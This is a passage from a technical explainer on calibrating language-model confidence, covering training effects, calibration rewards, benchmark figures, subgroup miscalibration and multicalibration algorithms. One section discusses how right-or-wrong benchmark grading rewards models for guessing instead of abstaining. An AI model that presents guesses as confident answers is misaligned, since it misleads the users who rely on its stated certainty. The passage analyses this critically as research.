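| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.297 | 228 | 117 | 0.160 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.298 | 211 | 70 | 0.123 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 0.395 | 231 | 1 | 0.148 |

The last column gives a lower limit on each model's ECE for its own answers. It uses Nel's averages, which count a number below 50 as confidence in "no". By this measure, GPT-5.2 is no longer the worst. The contrast is clearest at the top of the scale, where Nel's reliability data show an accuracy of 33.7 percent for GPT-5.2 at 90 and above. That figure is the share of those events that happened. Nel's separate count of wrong answers implies that GPT-5.2 was right about 72 percent of the time when its number was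 above 90.

The models appear overconfident, but by much less than the reported figures suggest. Even Claude's estimated ECE of 0.120 overstates its error, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster giving the same probabilities on 300 questions would have an estimated ECE of about 0.06. The ranking partly reflects which model followed the instruction, and the conclusion about extended reasoning has little support.

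### How training after pretraining changes calibration

During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, with the logarithmic score as its penalty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why this favours calibration. If the responses to which a model gives more than some threshold probability together get more probability than they should, scaling down their probabilities would lower the penalty, so training should remove the discrepancy. The argument covers only one threshold at a time and is weaker than a guarantee of low ECE. It is consistent with a plot that OpenAI published for GPT-4, in which option probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and much less so after reinforcement learning.

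Reinforcement learning rewards a model for the responses it produces, which can stop its option probabilities from measuring the chance that each option is correct. Suppose the evidence available to a model makes option A correct with probability 0.6 and option B with probability 0.4. The pretraining penalty is lowest when the model gives the options those same probabilities. If reinforcement learning instead gives the model 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model does best by choosing A every time, which means giving A a probability of 1.

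Müller and colleagues found this pattern in a separate experiment that compared the probabilities that pretrained, instruction-tuned and reasoning models gave to answer options. In most model families, but not Mistral's, instruction tuning pushed nearly all the probability onto one option. The results for reasoning models differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on an option early and also gave it nearly all the probability. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options in their written reasoning and were calibrated about as well as the pretrained models, or better. The developers do not publish enough about their training to show which step causes this difference.

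Müller and colleagues argue that recalibration cannot fix collapsed probabilities because they no longer contain any information about correctness. That holds for a complete collapse, but Mariya's results for Qwen show that probabilities can look collapsed and still separate right answers from wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues also found that adjusting a single temperature made a model trained on human feedback fairly well calibrated on several tests. A model's token probabilities are therefore worth checking with AUROC before they are abandoned.

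### Whether grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues also ask why models give confident false answers when they could say "I don't know". Part of their explanation is that facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it rarely saw in pretraining. They prove that a calibrated pretrained model will get such facts wrong at a rate at least close to the share of them that appear only once in its training text. A model could avoid these errors by declining to answer, but its probabilities would then no longer match that text. "Calibrated" here refers to the probability of text, so a model that says "I don't know" can still be perfectly calibrated about the answers it does give.

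Kalai and colleagues also argue that developers who compete on popular benchmarks have a reason to train models that guess. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, an answer with probability p of being correct earns p on average, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade this way. The tenth uses a graded scale that may give "I don't know" some credit.

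They propose that each question state a confidence target t. A wrong answer would then cost t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" would still earn 0. Answering gives an average score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the paper gives 2, which doesn't match its own formula). An evaluator could vary the target and check whether the model abstains when it should, without asking for a number at all.

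The arithmetic is sound, but it explains less than the title suggests. Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, but it doesn't reward presenting the guess as certain. A model that adds "20 percent confident" to its answer gets the same score. A survey of benchmarks also can't show that changing the grading would change the models. The results of Yax and colleagues suggest that a model with a firm false belief would overestimate its chance of being correct and answer anyway, whatever the penalty. Better grading should reduce guesses that the model can recognise as guesses.

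### Rewards for calibrated confidence

A more direct remedy is to make the stated confidence part of the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced a method called RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards). The model reasons, answers and states a confidence c, and it earns 1 point if the answer is correct, minus the Brier score for that answer. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the average reward is

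p − p(1 − p) − (c − p)² = p² − (c − p)².

The average reward is therefore highest when the confidence c equals p. That maximum rises with p, so training still rewards correct answers. With ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, the average reward would be p whatever c was. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while RLCR improved it substantially and kept accuracy high, including on kinds of questions absent from the training data.

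Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics problems and found that the binned ECE of its stated confidence fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model had learned to lower its confidence in general, without getting better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Its accuracy was 39.1 percent lower on the harder of two mathematics tests, but its mean confidence was only 9.7 percent lower.

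Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the confidences that models state before reinforcement learning starts. Qwen3-8B and two other models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5 percent of responses. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model produces. They prove that the push towards any confidence is proportional to how often the model already states it. Suppose an answer has a 30 percent chance of being correct, and the model states 0.95 in 99 percent of its responses and 0.3 in the rest. Stating 0.3 gets a much better reward, but the push towards it is about 25 times weaker than if the model stated each number half the time.

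Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of training on examples before the reinforcement learning. For each question, they sample 50 responses and give each one a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that are correct and its own label, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If 60 percent are correct, the correct responses get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The training set has the same number of examples for each target. The model learns to state low confidence on wrong responses without learning to imitate their reasoning. The targets themselves are not calibrated, because every response with a target of 0.8 in this example is correct. They are meant to get the model to use the whole confidence scale, so that reinforcement learning can then correct the numbers. Across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement learning methods, CalibSFT improved both calibration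 and discrimination, while accuracy stayed about the same.

### Figures for recent models

The most extensive public list of calibration errors is the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by experts. Each model states a confidence with its answer, another model grades the answer, and Scale Labs computes an RMS calibration error. In late 2026, the most accurate entry was right on 54.8 percent and had a calibration error of 0.39. Two others had accuracies of 46.5 and 46.4 percent but calibration errors of 0.20 and 0.51, so accuracy cannot explain the difference in calibration. Claude Opus 4.6 had an error of 0.46, GPT-5 Pro 0.49 and Kimi K2.5 0.67. Anthropic's newer Sonnet 5.5 has an accuracy of 46.1 percent and is listed without a calibration error.

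Random confidences provide a baseline for these errors. OpenAI's o3 had a calibration error of 0.34 on the same exam, far below the 0.83 of its predecessor o1. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, kept o3's answers but replaced each confidence with a random number from 0 to 100, which gave an error of 0.36. The error was lower for o3 than for o1 mainly because o3 spread its confidences over the whole scale, with little relation to which answers were correct. For a model that is right about half the time, random confidences have an RMS error of about 0.29. Of the three late-2026 entries just described, only the one with an error of 0.20 has a lower error than that.

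The exam itself also inflates these errors. Scale Labs accepted a question only if several leading models failed on it (for multiple choice, if they did no better than chance). Selecting questions this way can make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Scale Labs did not use newer models to select questions, but these models are likely to share some of the older models' mistakes. Wrong answer keys have a similar effect because they mark confident correct answers as errors. According to an encyclopedia article on *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30 percent of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The exam's organisers have revised the questions since then.

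The same models can be underconfident on easy questions. Han and colleagues also tested o3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it was right 97 percent of the time but stated an average confidence of 84 percent. Its RMS error was 0.24. Asking o3 to explain its confidence reduced the error to 0.09, even though it never gave the explanation.

Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, measured how well calibrated the stated confidence of nine models was, using bins 0.1 wide. GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.45 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and 0.07 on easier trivia, where GPT-4-turbo reached 0.025. When GPT-4o could choose each SimpleQA answer from a list of one correct and three false options, its ECE fell to 0.037. Much of that improvement came from its accuracy rising from 35 to 73 percent.

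## How good overall calibration can hide failures in subgroups

The invented table has 400 answers with a confidence of 0.7, and 280 of them are correct, so this level is perfectly calibrated. Suppose half of the 400 answers are about medicine and half about history.

| Answers at 0.7 | Number | Correct | Share correct | Share correct minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
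| History | 200 | 180 | 0.90 | +0.20 |
| Both | 400 | 280 | 0.70 | 0 |

Someone who asks only medical questions would take 0.7 to mean a 30 percent chance of error, but the real chance is 50 percent. If this user loses 1 unit by checking an answer and 2.5 units by trusting a wrong one, the average loss from trusting an answer seems to be 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 units, so the user checks nothing. The actual average loss is 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 units, more than the 1 unit lost by checking.

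Recalibrating the confidence can't fix this, because Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression all replace 0.7 with the same new number for both subjects. Lowering it to 0.5 would be correct for medicine but leave history off by 0.4. With any new number, the errors for the two subjects add up to at least 0.4. A correction that helps both subjects has to use information besides the confidence.

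### Cancellation, dilution and a changed mix

In this example, opposite errors cancel, and such errors can be very large. Among answers given a confidence of 0.9, a subgroup making up a tenth of them could be entirely wrong and the rest entirely right, and the forecasts at that confidence level would still be perfectly calibrated overall.

Miscalibration in a small group can also go unnoticed without any cancellation. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.9. It is calibrated on 980 of them but gets only 8 of the other 20, which are about veterinary medicine, right. Its accuracy on those 20 is 0.5 below its confidence, but this adds only 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 to the overall ECE. The system gets about 890 answers right instead of the expected 900, and chance alone typically moves that total by 9 or 10. Checking the veterinary answers separately would reveal the problem, because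 a calibrated system would get about 18 of the 20 right, give or take one or two.

Finally, the mix of questions can change, as in the earlier tax-law example. Suppose 80 percent of the answers that users receive with a forecast of 0.7 are medical. The share correct is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58, so the errors that cancelled in the evaluation now leave the system overconfident by 0.12.

Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, measured the effect of a change of language on 25 "decision models", which are language models fine-tuned to give a probability for each of several options, such as which tool to call. For each model, they found the lowest probability threshold at which 95 percent of the accepted English answers were correct. When they applied the same thresholds to the same items in Tamil, 90.0 percent of the accepted answers were correct,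 so the error rate doubled.

### What the overall error implies about the groups

Suppose the groups form a partition, so that every answer belongs to exactly one. Among the answers with confidence s, let w_g be the fraction that belong to group g, and let c_g be the share of those that are correct. The overall share correct, c, is the weighted average of the c_g, so

|c − s| = |Σ w_g (c_g − s)| ≤ Σ w_g |c_g − s|,

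by Jensen's inequality, as with gaps inside a bin. Now average both sides over all the answers. The left side becomes the overall ECE. On the right, the terms for each group add up to that group's ECE times its share of the answers. Therefore

overall ECE ≤ weighted average of the groups' ECEs.

So if the overall ECE is 0.1, at least one group has an ECE of 0.1 or more. But a group can have an ECE that high even when the overall ECE is lower. At the 0.7 level, for example, the overall error is 0 but the error for each subject is 0.2. If the two subjects do equally well at the table's other levels, the overall ECE is 0.04 and the weighted average of the subjects' ECEs is 0.12.

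The inequality also holds for binned estimates that use the same answers and bins, but each group contains fewer answers, so the group estimates have more upward bias. For the recalibrated table, chance alone gives an average estimate of about 0.02 with 1,000 answers. Dividing those answers at random into ten groups would raise the average to about 0.06, even though the groups don't differ. An evaluator should correct for this noise or compare the group estimates with estimates for random groups of the same sizes.

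### Grouping loss

An evaluator may not know in advance which groups to check. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, estimate how much the true probabilities vary among answers with the same confidence, a quantity known as the grouping loss. Let S be an answer's confidence, C the calibration function at S, and Q = E[Y | X] the true probability that the answer is correct. Then

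Brier score = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)].

The first term is the calibration term from the earlier split of the Brier score. The second is the grouping loss, which is the variance of Q among answers with the same confidence, averaged over confidence levels. The third is the loss that a forecaster who knows Q would still have. Suppose that, among answers with confidence 0.7, every medical answer has a Q of 0.5 and every history answer has a Q of 0.9. The three terms at that confidence are then 0, 0.04 and 0.17.

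One-to-one recalibration leaves the grouping loss unchanged, because the same answers still share a confidence. Merging levels can only increase it.

Nobody can observe Q for a single answer, but the average of Q over a region of similar questions is just the share correct there. The variance of Q at a given confidence is the variance between the regions' averages plus the average variance inside the regions. The variance between regions can be estimated, and it is a lower bound on the grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate it as follows:

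1. Group the confidences into bins, for example 15 of equal width.
2. Using half of the labelled data, fit a decision tree that divides each bin into regions with different shares correct. The tree uses the network's internal representation of each input.
3. Using the other half, compute the share correct in each region, and average the squared differences from the share correct in the whole bin.
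4. Subtract the part of this average that sampling noise would produce.
5. Subtract the variance of the calibration function within each bin.

Separate data are needed in step 3 because a tree can always find regions that differ by chance in the data used to fit it. For step 4, suppose a bin has n answers with a share ȳ correct, and its regions have n_j answers with shares ȳ_j correct. The corrected value is

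Σ (n_j/n)(ȳ_j − ȳ)² − Σ (n_j/n) ȳ_j(1 − ȳ_j)/(n_j − 1) + ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(n − 1).

For the split by subject, this is 0.0397, barely below the uncorrected 0.04. With only ten answers per subject and the same shares correct, it would be 0.032. Binning hides calibration error but inflates the grouping loss, which is why step 5 is needed. For example, putting answers with calibrated forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 into one bin creates a spread that the original forecast did not have.

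Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 image classifiers on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 pictures showing familiar objects in forms such as paintings, toys and tattoos. Most had substantial grouping loss, even after isotonic regression. After this step, one network, ConvNeXt Tiny, was calibrated on average but strongly overconfident on one kind of image and underconfident on another. There was little or no sign of grouping loss on ordinary photographs. A language model trained on five topics from a question-and-answer site similarly showed evidence of grouping loss on five new topics but not on the original ones. Hidden group errors therefore seem most likely when the inputs differ from the training data.

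A low estimate does not show that the groups are calibrated, because the tree may have missed the miscalibrated regions. Even the true grouping loss can be uninformative. If a system always gives the same answer to the same question, Q is always 0 or 1, and the grouping loss at the 0.7 level is 0.21, which is the entire Brier score at that level. A user needs to know how much of the variation in Q someone could predict from information available in advance.

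### Errors measured by topic and language

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked the language model Mistral-7B when 5,000 people were born and measured confidence by the agreement among repeated answers. The overall reliability curve was close to the diagonal. Calibration was satisfactory on questions about Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Yet the estimated grouping loss was only 0.002, compared with a calibration term of 0.013. Grouping loss is an average over all answers, so it too can be low when one group is badly affected.

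Topics can differ just as much. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) recalibrated Qwen3-8B's P(True) for its own answers by histogram binning on all topics together, which should leave little pooled error. It then measured the squared calibration error within topics, formed by clustering similar questions.

| Benchmark | Topics | Mean squared error across topics | Squared error, worst topic | RMS error, worst topic |
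|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 39 | 0.011 | 0.061 | 0.25 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 42 | 0.027 | 0.133 | 0.36 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 27 | 0.022 | 0.084 | 0.29 |
| PopQA (facts about people and things) | 34 | 0.041 | 0.436 | 0.66 |

The MMLU mean may be largely noise. Its topics have about 160 test answers each, and if the recalibrated forecast had about ten levels, chance alone would produce an error of roughly 0.008. Chance can't explain the worst PopQA topic, where confidence was typically off by about two-thirds of the scale. Correcting each topic separately reduced PopQA's largest topic-level error to 0.090, although errors remained within topics.

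Researchers now often compare calibration between languages. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight families of open models on exam questions in 15 languages, and seven had a higher average ECE in the other languages than in English. The difference was large for DeepSeek (26.2 percent in the other languages, 9.1 percent in English) and small for Qwen3 (13.7 and 12.1 percent).

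The paper's most striking figures are for LLaMA3, whose ECE is 4.6 percent in English, 23.1 percent on average in the other languages and 41.9 percent in Chinese. These figures are hard to reconcile with the Brier scores in the same table. An ECE of 0.419 implies a calibration term of at least 0.176. The model answered 23 percent of the Chinese questions correctly and its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, so the rest of the Brier score should add nearly 0.18. The total should be about 0.35, but the reported score is 0.196. The 22.2 percent average for LLaMA3 over all 15 languages is also a mean of per-language ECEs, and an ECE computed on the pooled answers could be much lower.

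Du and colleagues compared languages on matching items. In English, their models' average confidence was only 0.4 percentage points above their accuracy. In the other 13 languages, this overconfidence was larger by 1.6 points on average and by 3.5 points in Swahili. Some combinations of language and task had much larger increases, for example 11.6 points for judging harmful content in Swahili and 8.4 points for factual knowledge in Tamil. But on reasoning tasks, confidence and accuracy fell by about the same amount.

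In the same paper, pooling all of a language's held-out items gave an average ECE of 4.1 percent. When ECE was calculated separately for 17 types of task and then averaged, it reached 7.2 percent in English and 9.8 percent in Thai. The two calculations used somewhat different items, and each benchmark had at most 100 items per language, so noise could account for much of the difference.

The way evaluators translate a test can also hide a group's errors. On items translated by people, models were 1.9 points more overconfident in other languages than in English. On items that Du and colleagues translated with a language model, they were no more overconfident than in English. The human and machine translations covered different tasks, but in a separate check on identical questions, the models were more accurate on the machine translation in all 23 comparisons. Machine-translated text may be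 easier for language models than the text real users write.

Training can widen the differences between groups. Huang and colleagues found that instruction tuning on data without any Yoruba made models more confident on Yoruba questions but not more accurate. The worst-calibrated group can also depend on the model. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), the average ECE of three fine-tuned models was highest in management, at 0.200. One of them, Qwen3-4B, had an ECE of 0.358 there, while GPT-4.1-nano had 0.096, close to its average of 0.092 across all fields.

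### Which group's success rate is the answer's probability?

Suppose that 250 of the 400 answers at 0.7 are a single word, and 200 of those are correct. A one-word medical answer at 0.7 then belongs to the medical answers, which are right 50 percent of the time, the one-word answers, which are right 80 percent of the time, and the full set of 400, which is right 70 percent of the time. It isn't clear which of these percentages is the probability that this answer is correct.

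The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class in 1949. According to *Computing Reference Classes* (2013), his solution was to use the narrowest class with adequate statistics. That doesn't settle the example, because neither the group of medical answers nor the group of one-word answers contains the other, and there may be too few one-word medical answers to give a reliable rate. Doctors face the same difficulty, since valid models based on different risk factors can give the same patient very different risks (Stern, 2010, *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*).

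The philosopher Alan Hájek distinguishes a metaphysical version of the reference class problem, about whether an event has one true probability, from an epistemic version, about which class to use. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) treats probabilities as something people construct and argues that the problem is not really a problem. That may answer the metaphysical version, but an evaluator still has to decide which groups to check.

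In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) considers two ways of connecting individuals and groups, one of which starts from group frequencies. Suppose a student called Karl is about to take a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be his own failure rate across all exams or the failure rate of all students on this exam. Both seem reasonable, but they usually differ. Describing Karl in more detail doesn't solve the problem, because fewer and fewer people match the description until only Karl is left, and there is little reason to expect the failure rate to stabilize as the group shrinks.

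The other approach starts from individual forecasts and tests them on groups. Suppose it rains every second day and a forecaster always says 50 percent. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated overall, but it always rains on the odd days. Dawid therefore requires calibration on every subset of days that one can select using only the forecaster's information. If two forecasters use the same information and both meet this requirement, their forecasts must become nearly identical in the long run.

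This identifies probabilities only relative to the information used. In the example, 0.7 is the right forecast for someone who sees only the confidence, while 0.5 and 0.9 are right for someone who also sees the subject. Even then, the result holds only in the limit, so any finite number of forecasts could be changed without violating the requirement. No method is guaranteed to satisfy the requirement whatever the outcomes. Dawid concludes that objective individual risks do not exist, but that forecasts that pass enough tests deserve some trust. He also accepts that a forecaster may deliberately use less information, because very detailed forecasts are harder to get right.

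### Reconciling two forecasts

Dawid's result concerns an infinite sequence of forecasts. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) shows what two forecasters can achieve with a finite sample. Suppose forecaster A replaces each 0.7 with the share of answers on the same subject that were correct, and forecaster B replaces it with the share of answers of the same length that were correct.

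| Answers at 0.7 | Number | Correct | Share correct | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, one word | 80 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Medicine, longer | 120 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| History, one word | 170 | 160 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| History, longer | 30 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.53 |

Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, yet they differ by 0.3 on the one-word medical answers. Roth and colleagues' method uses such disagreements to find errors:

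1. Find the answers on which the forecasts differ by more than a tolerance ε. Stop if these are less than a fraction α of all answers.
2. Separate the answers where A is higher from those where B is higher.
3. In each set, compare the average of each forecast with the share correct. Choose the set and forecast for which the set's size times the squared gap is largest.
4. Shift that forecast by the gap throughout the set, then return to step 1.

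With ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05, the method first lowers B's forecast for one-word medical answers from 0.80 to 0.50. It then lowers A's forecast for longer history answers from 0.90 to 0.67. The forecasts now differ by at most 0.13, so the method stops. It identified one-word medical answers as a group from the disagreement between the forecasts, although neither forecaster had treated them as one.

The process always ends, because each correction lowers one forecaster's Brier score by at least a fixed amount and a Brier score can't fall below zero. While the forecasts disagree on a fraction α of the answers, at least one of the two sets contains a fraction α/2 or more of all the answers. The two forecasters' averages on that set differ by more than ε, so at least one average is off by ε/2 or more. Correcting it lowers that forecaster's Brier score by at least (α/2)(ε/2)² = αε²/8, apart from rounding.

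The method's guarantee requires on the order of 1/(α³ε²) labelled answers, ignoring logarithmic factors. Roth and colleagues call this number remarkably small because it doesn't depend on how complicated the forecasts are. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the expression equals 800,000, compared with 2,000 for estimating the success rate of a single group that makes up 5 percent of the answers. Few evaluators of question-answering systems have 800,000 labelled answers, though the method may work with far fewer than the guarantee requires.

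Roth and colleagues guarantee that forecasters will agree, but not that their forecasts will be right. If two forecasters both give 0.5 to the one-word medical answers, they can't tell whether each answer has a 50% chance of being correct or whether half are certain to be correct and half certain to be wrong, unless questions repeat.

Roth and colleagues also consider an objection from Kasey, one of the 1 percent of people on whom two reconciled forecasts still disagree. They reply that such cases are rare enough to send to a panel of experts or to decide in the person's favour. This works if someone runs both forecasts and notices the disagreement. But the remaining cases may all belong to one group, such as medical questions in Tamil. They prove that after reconciliation, the average forecasts for a group that makes up a fraction μ of the answers differ by at most α/μ + ε. With α = 0.01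 and ε = 0.05, that is 0.15 for a group with 10 percent of the answers. For a group with 1 percent it is 1.05, which guarantees nothing because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. An evaluator who cares about a group that small therefore needs enough labelled answers from the group itself.

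## Calibrating across many overlapping groups

Groups can overlap, as the medical answers and the one-word answers do, and users may care about any of them. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed listing the groups that matter and requiring calibration within all of them at once. They call this multicalibration. It is perfect if

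E[Y | f(X) = s, X in g] = s

for every group g on the list and every confidence s that occurs in it. Their approximate version allows a gap of up to α at each level, and ignores levels that together hold at most a fraction α of the group.

Multiaccuracy is the weaker requirement that average confidence equal accuracy in each group. To see the difference, suppose the table's 0.9 and 0.5 levels also divide evenly between medicine and history, with the same share correct in both subjects. Average confidence is then 0.74 in each subject, but accuracy is 0.66 in medicine and 0.82 in history. Lowering every medical confidence by 0.08 and raising every history confidence by 0.08 makes average confidence equal accuracy in both subjects.

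| Original confidence | Medicine: new confidence | Medicine: share correct | History: new confidence | History: share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

None of the six new confidences matches the share of answers that are correct in its group, and the gap for the history answers at 0.98 is larger than before. Multicalibration would require all six to match.

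### Correcting one cell at a time

Call the answers in one group at one confidence level a cell. If groups don't overlap, an evaluator can recalibrate each one separately. Overlapping groups need a method that repeats its corrections. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, describe this variant of Hébert-Johnson's algorithm:

1. Round every confidence to a grid, such as multiples of 0.1.
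2. For each cell, multiply its fraction of all answers by the squared gap between its confidence and its share correct.
3. Add up these weighted squared gaps within each group. Stop if no group's total exceeds a tolerance α.
4. Otherwise, take the cell with the largest weighted squared gap, replace its confidence with its share correct, round to the grid, and return to step 2.

In the table, with α = 0.002, the largest weighted squared gaps are at the 0.7 level. Medicine has 200 of the 1,000 answers there and a gap of 0.2, which gives 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008, and history has the same. The first correction lowers the forecasts for these medical answers from 0.7 to 0.5, and the Brier score falls from 0.186 to 0.178. The second raises the forecasts for the history answers from 0.7 to 0.9, and the score falls to 0.170. Both groups' totals are now below 0.002, so the algorithm stops.

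The algorithm always stops because each correction lowers the Brier score, as in Roth and colleagues' method for reconciling two forecasts. Here the reduction equals the weighted squared gap, apart from rounding. If a group's total exceeds α and the grid has about 1/α levels, at least one of the group's cells must contribute about α² or more. The Brier score starts at no more than 1, so there can be at most about 1/α² corrections. Detommaso and colleagues give a limit of 4/α², which allows for rounding.

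Correcting one group can worsen the calibration of another. Of the 200 history answers that moved from 0.7 to 0.9, 30 are longer than one word, and 20 of those are correct. If longer answers are also a group, the algorithm may lower the confidence of these 30 to 0.67. The other 170 history answers stay at 0.9, but 160 of them are correct, a share of 0.94. History was exactly calibrated among the answers that moved before this correction, and is now off by 0.04. The algorithm may have to correct history again, but the Brier score has still fallen.

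Corrections can also give the same forecast to answers that should have different ones. The 200 medical answers that moved to 0.5 joined 100 others that already had that forecast, of which 60 were correct. The algorithm treats all 300 as one cell, so it can at best forecast 0.53 for all of them, the share correct in the whole cell, instead of 0.50 for the medical answers that moved and 0.60 for the others.

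Fedorova and colleagues show that, because of merging, adding a group can make the final confidences less accurate. In their example, three equally common questions have true probabilities of 1, 0 and 0.6 and confidences of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. With the first two questions as the only group, the algorithm corrects both, and the mean squared distance from the true probabilities falls from 0.48 to 0.05. If the full set is added as a second group, the algorithm first corrects the two questions at 0.2 together. Their average true probability is 0.8, so it moves both to 0.8, which is already the confidence of the remaining question. The example uses a large tolerance of 0.2, so the algorithm stops there, with a mean squared distance of 0.24.

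### Language-model confidence by topic

Detommaso and colleagues applied multicalibration to language models' confidence in their own answers. Questions don't come with a list of groups, so the researchers formed groups either by clustering questions with similar content or by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each item, such as whether it concerns mathematics or needs at least high-school knowledge. With either method, the system must determine which groups a new question belongs to before it can correct the confidence.

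They found that the algorithm overfits because it keeps estimating the share of correct answers from cells with few answers. Their revised version corrects all of a group's answers above or below a confidence threshold, which gives larger cells, and fits a two-parameter curve to each cell instead of a single number. It stops when the Brier score on separate data no longer falls or when the next cell is too small.

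They tested four open models, starting from P(True). The table below averages their squared calibration errors over 16 topics of MMLU exam questions. The methods that use groups relied on the yes-or-no questions but not the topics.

| Method | Uses groups | Mean squared calibration error within topics |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | no | 0.091 |
| Original multicalibration algorithm | yes | 0.041 |
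| Histogram binning | no | 0.032 |
| One two-parameter curve for all answers | no | 0.027 |
| Right average in each group | yes | 0.027 |
| Revised multicalibration algorithm | yes | 0.023 |

The revised algorithm had the lowest error in 10 of the 16 topics. But a single curve that ignores the groups achieved more than nine-tenths of the same improvement, so most of the error within topics was common to all of them. The original algorithm did worse than histogram binning, even though histogram binning isn't designed for groups.

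### Groups based on the model's reasoning

Calibration within topics can hide opposite errors, just as overall calibration can. Fedorova and colleagues looked for such errors by grouping Qwen3-8B's responses according to the reasoning it writes before it answers. A larger model, Gemma4-31B, read each piece of reasoning without seeing the original question or the correct answer. It then answered ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reasoning expresses uncertainty, treats at least two answers as plausible, retracts an earlier claim or checks a step independently. Each question defines a group, and a response can belong to several.

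The main example comes from computer security questions in MMLU, after correction by topic. Responses with confidences between 0.7 and 0.8 looked calibrated, with an average confidence of 76.1 percent and an accuracy of 74.7 percent. But accuracy was 50.0 percent where the reasoning had weighed several plausible answers and 90.6 percent for the rest, though average confidence was about 76 percent in both groups.

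These percentages correspond to 17 correct out of 34 and 48 out of 53. If the confidences in the first group were right, the chance of 17 or fewer correct answers would be about one in a thousand. That would be strong evidence of miscalibration if the group had been chosen in advance. But the 39 topics, ten questions about the reasoning and several confidence bands formed many groups from which the example could have been picked, and a few of them would look this bad by chance.

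The Brier scores on separate test questions are better evidence. Fedorova and colleagues ran the original algorithm with different lists of groups.

| Groups | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (histogram binning) | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
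| Reduction from adding reasoning to topics | 11.3% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |

Correcting for reasoning groups alone did better than correcting for topics alone on every benchmark except PopQA. It also reduced errors within topics not used in the correction. On PopQA, the worst topic then had a squared calibration error of 0.192, less than half its error after histogram binning. Correcting for topics directly did better, so a provider that needs calibration on a particular topic should still include that topic. Adding reasoning groups to the topics made no clear difference to the worst topic on any benchmark.

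Part of the gain may come from the labelling model's own knowledge. Gemma4-31B is larger than Qwen3-8B and might detect a factual mistake in the reasoning, which could affect its answers to the ten questions. When the much smaller Qwen3-4B did the labelling, adding reasoning groups reduced the Brier score by only about 2 to 5 percent. But the reasoning text itself does contain useful information about errors. Fedorova and colleagues also tried groups that need no labelling model, based on simple features of the text such as its length and how often it contains words like "perhaps". These groups achieved about 60 percent of the original gain on three benchmarks, though very little on PopQA.

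The corrections depend on labelled answers to similar questions. Fedorova and colleagues fitted them on one benchmark and tested them on another, in all twelve combinations. Using both kinds of groups always did better than using topics alone, but it could still make the forecasts worse. The model was right 21 percent of the time on PopQA and 83 percent of the time on MMLU, and corrections fitted on PopQA raised the Brier score on MMLU from 0.233 to 0.269.

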